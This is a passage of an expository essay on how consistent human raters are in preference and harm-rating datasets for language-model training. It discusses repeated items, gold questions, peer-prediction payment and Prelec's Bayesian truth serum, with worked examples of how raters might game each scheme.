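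The sample is small, so the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same," so some of the mismatches were probably shifts to neutral rather than reversals. The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model. This gave them cleaner data but removed many of the close comparisons.

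In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again after a substantial delay, their rating never changed by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, though, and on a preference scale a one-point change could turn "slightly better" into no preference.

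Experts don't always reproduce their own labels either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption." The expert repeated the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29 across the three myths, even though the expert had devised the labeling scheme. This was one person doing an unusual task, and the gaps between rounds were much longer than in most labeling jobs.

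### When a rater has no settled opinion

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that raters are sometimes inconsistent because they have no opinion to report. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have formed a preference on the spot each time, based on whatever seemed important, and found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second.

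The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot, and attributed only four to problems such as task confusion. These classifications are uncertain, because a rater who scores a greeting carelessly looks the same as one who has no opinion about it. But if many raters are inconsistent on the same item, offering a "no preference" option may help more than replacing them.

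Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. In 17 percent of cases where two prompts had essentially the same meaning, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. A developer who repeats items with new wording is therefore testing sensitivity to phrasing as well as attention.

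Removing inconsistent raters can also change a dataset's harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so a consistency filter would have made the dataset stricter. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper links inconsistency to more permissive judgments. Part of the link may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

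Filtering raters by consistency may be less likely than using an answer key to exclude particular groups, because raters' demographics, political views and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

### Raters who are consistent for the wrong reasons

A rater who remembers choosing A can choose it again without rereading the item. Developers can reduce this problem by waiting before repeating an item and by hiding the earlier answer. A longer wait makes raters less likely to remember their answer but gives them more time to genuinely change their minds, so there is no ideal interval.

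*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the two responses when it repeated items, which also catches raters who always click A. These raters would pass every repeat shown in the original order. With the order reversed, they would pick the other response and fail every repeat, while someone choosing at random would fail about half.

Reversal doesn't catch a rater who always chooses the longer response. This rater's answers never change, so a ranking by self-agreement would put them above careful raters who sometimes change their minds. Liu and colleagues' model doesn't allow for such raters, because it assumes that inattentive raters choose at random. But in interviews for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people who had compared long responses admitted that they sometimes skimmed and used simple rules to decide which was better.

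A bonus for self-agreement would give raters more reason to follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. Clear-cut gold questions can catch raters who do this if the longer response is sometimes plainly wrong, so repeated items and gold questions work better together than separately.

Repeated items also miss raters who consistently misunderstand the question. A rater who thinks "helpful" means "informative," when the developer also cares about emotional support, may give the same answers every time. To find this misunderstanding, the developer has to ask raters how they interpret the word or have them explain some of their choices.

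Raters who copy a chatbot's choices may look especially reliable. In Shvets's study, three families of language models agreed with their own earlier labels with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, much higher than the expert's. Shvets therefore suggests treating unusually stable labels as a possible sign that a model produced them. The comparison favors the models, because they relabeled the items almost immediately while the expert waited weeks or months. Removing preference raters for being too consistent would also exclude people with firm opinions.

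### Paying raters for agreement above chance

Peer prediction works without an answer key by paying raters according to how their answers relate to their peers' answers. If it paid for simple agreement, everyone could answer "safe" every time and agree perfectly. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) solve this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. They had in mind tasks such as spotting adult content and grading other students' work in large online courses.

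The scheme compares each rater with a partner on an item they have both labeled. It then uses their answers to other items, which they didn't share, to see how often each of them gives each label. Suppose a rater marked 80 percent of those other items unsafe and the partner marked 60 percent unsafe. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree with probability

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

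If they agree on the shared item, the rater earns 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 units. If they disagree, the rater loses 0.56 units. The developer can add a fixed payment to every item so no one ends up owing money.

If everyone always answers "safe," they agree every time, but their expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Raters who flip coins earn zero on average. To earn more, a rater has to match the partner's answers on particular items, which in the model requires reading the items.

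Suppose that half the items are truly unsafe and that careful raters judge each one correctly 95 percent of the time. Two of them agree on 90.5 percent of items, compared with 50 percent by chance, so each earns 0.405 units per item. In general, if careful raters are right with probability p, they earn on average

2(2p − 1)² × (share of unsafe items) × (share of safe items).

The formula printed in the paper omits the factor of 2, but this does not affect its conclusions.

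Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else reads carefully and answers honestly, each rater earns most by doing the same. No other stable pattern pays raters more, though everyone could earn as much by reading carefully and then reversing every answer. The developer can also include a few trusted people who always work honestly. Careful reading then earns something even if all the other raters guess, so universal guessing is no longer stable.

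Close preference comparisons weaken the incentive just as they weaken expert audits. If careful raters choose the majority's answer 60 percent of the time, independently on each item, two of them agree on 52 percent of items and each earn an average of only 0.02 units per item. Suppose a rater would want 10 pence for the effort of reading an item. On the clear items above, each unit must be worth about 25 pence to make reading worthwhile. On the contested items it must be worth £5, so a rater earns £5 less for disagreeing on an item than for agreeing, and most people would probably feel that their pay depended on luck.

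### Sincere minorities and shared shortcuts

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that every item has a true answer, even though nobody checks it, and that careful raters are more likely than not to find it. Under these assumptions, a rater who often disagrees with the majority looks inaccurate, but that conclusion may be wrong for preferences.

Suppose raters' choices in a set of comparisons depend only on how cautious they think a chatbot should be. Sixty percent always prefer the more open response, and 40 percent the more cautious one. The developer shows the responses in random order, so chance agreement is 50 percent. A rater in the majority agrees with a random partner 60 percent of the time and earns 0.1 units per item. An honest rater in the minority agrees only 40 percent of the time and loses 0.1, while a rater who flipped a coin would average zero. The minority rater could earn more by pretending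 to share the majority's view.

The penalty is smaller in a job that also contains clear-cut items. If everyone agrees on half the items, the honest minority rater earns an average of 0.2 units per item and the majority rater earns 0.3. Honest work then pays better than guessing, but the minority rater still earns a third less for equally careful work and so has a reason to hide their view.

The scheme relies on raters not knowing their partners, which makes it harder for two people to coordinate. But a larger group can coordinate without knowing the pairings. If all the raters agree in a group chat to choose the longer response, they will match every time. When the order is random, the longer response appears first about half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is only 50 percent. Each rater then earns 0.5 units per item, more than the 0.405 that careful raters earn on clear items.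 Raters who all consult the same chatbot could earn nearly as much without discussing it.

The proof does not rule out raters habitually choosing the longer response, because it assumes that raters who make no effort know nothing about the item. In practice, they can see at a glance which response is longer. Including a few trusted raters wouldn't stop this either. Suppose one partner in ten is trusted, the others choose the longer response, and the longer response is better only half the time. Choosing the longer response would still earn 0.45 units per item, while careful reading would earn only about 0.04.

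### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is better suited to questions without a true answer. Raters give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted, plus a separate reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose 40 percent of raters prefer the cautious response, but on average raters predicted that 30 percent would. The score for choosing it is the natural logarithm of 40/30, or about 0.29. The other 60 percent chose the open response, compared with a predicted 70 percent, so their score is the logarithm of 60/70, or about −0.15. The minority therefore earns more for its answer than the majority. If raters had instead predicted that 50 percent would choose the cautious response, the minority would have scored about −0.22.

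The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who prefers the cautious response will usually predict more support for it than others do. They will therefore see it as the answer most likely to be more popular than the crowd predicts, so honesty seems to be their best strategy even if they expect to be in the minority.

According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, Prelec's scheme guarantees that honest answering is the best-paid stable outcome only when each item has a very large number of raters. Preference datasets often have only three to five per item, so one person's answer can shift the vote share by 20 percentage points or more. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum when everyone always gives the same answer, so raters could earn more by colluding than by answering honestly.

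The truth serum also assumes that people have already formed an opinion, as buyers have of a product they own. Preference raters have to read two responses before they can form an opinion, and the scheme wasn't designed to make that effort worthwhile. A rater who knows that most pairs in a job split about 60–40 could make a reasonable prediction without reading either response.
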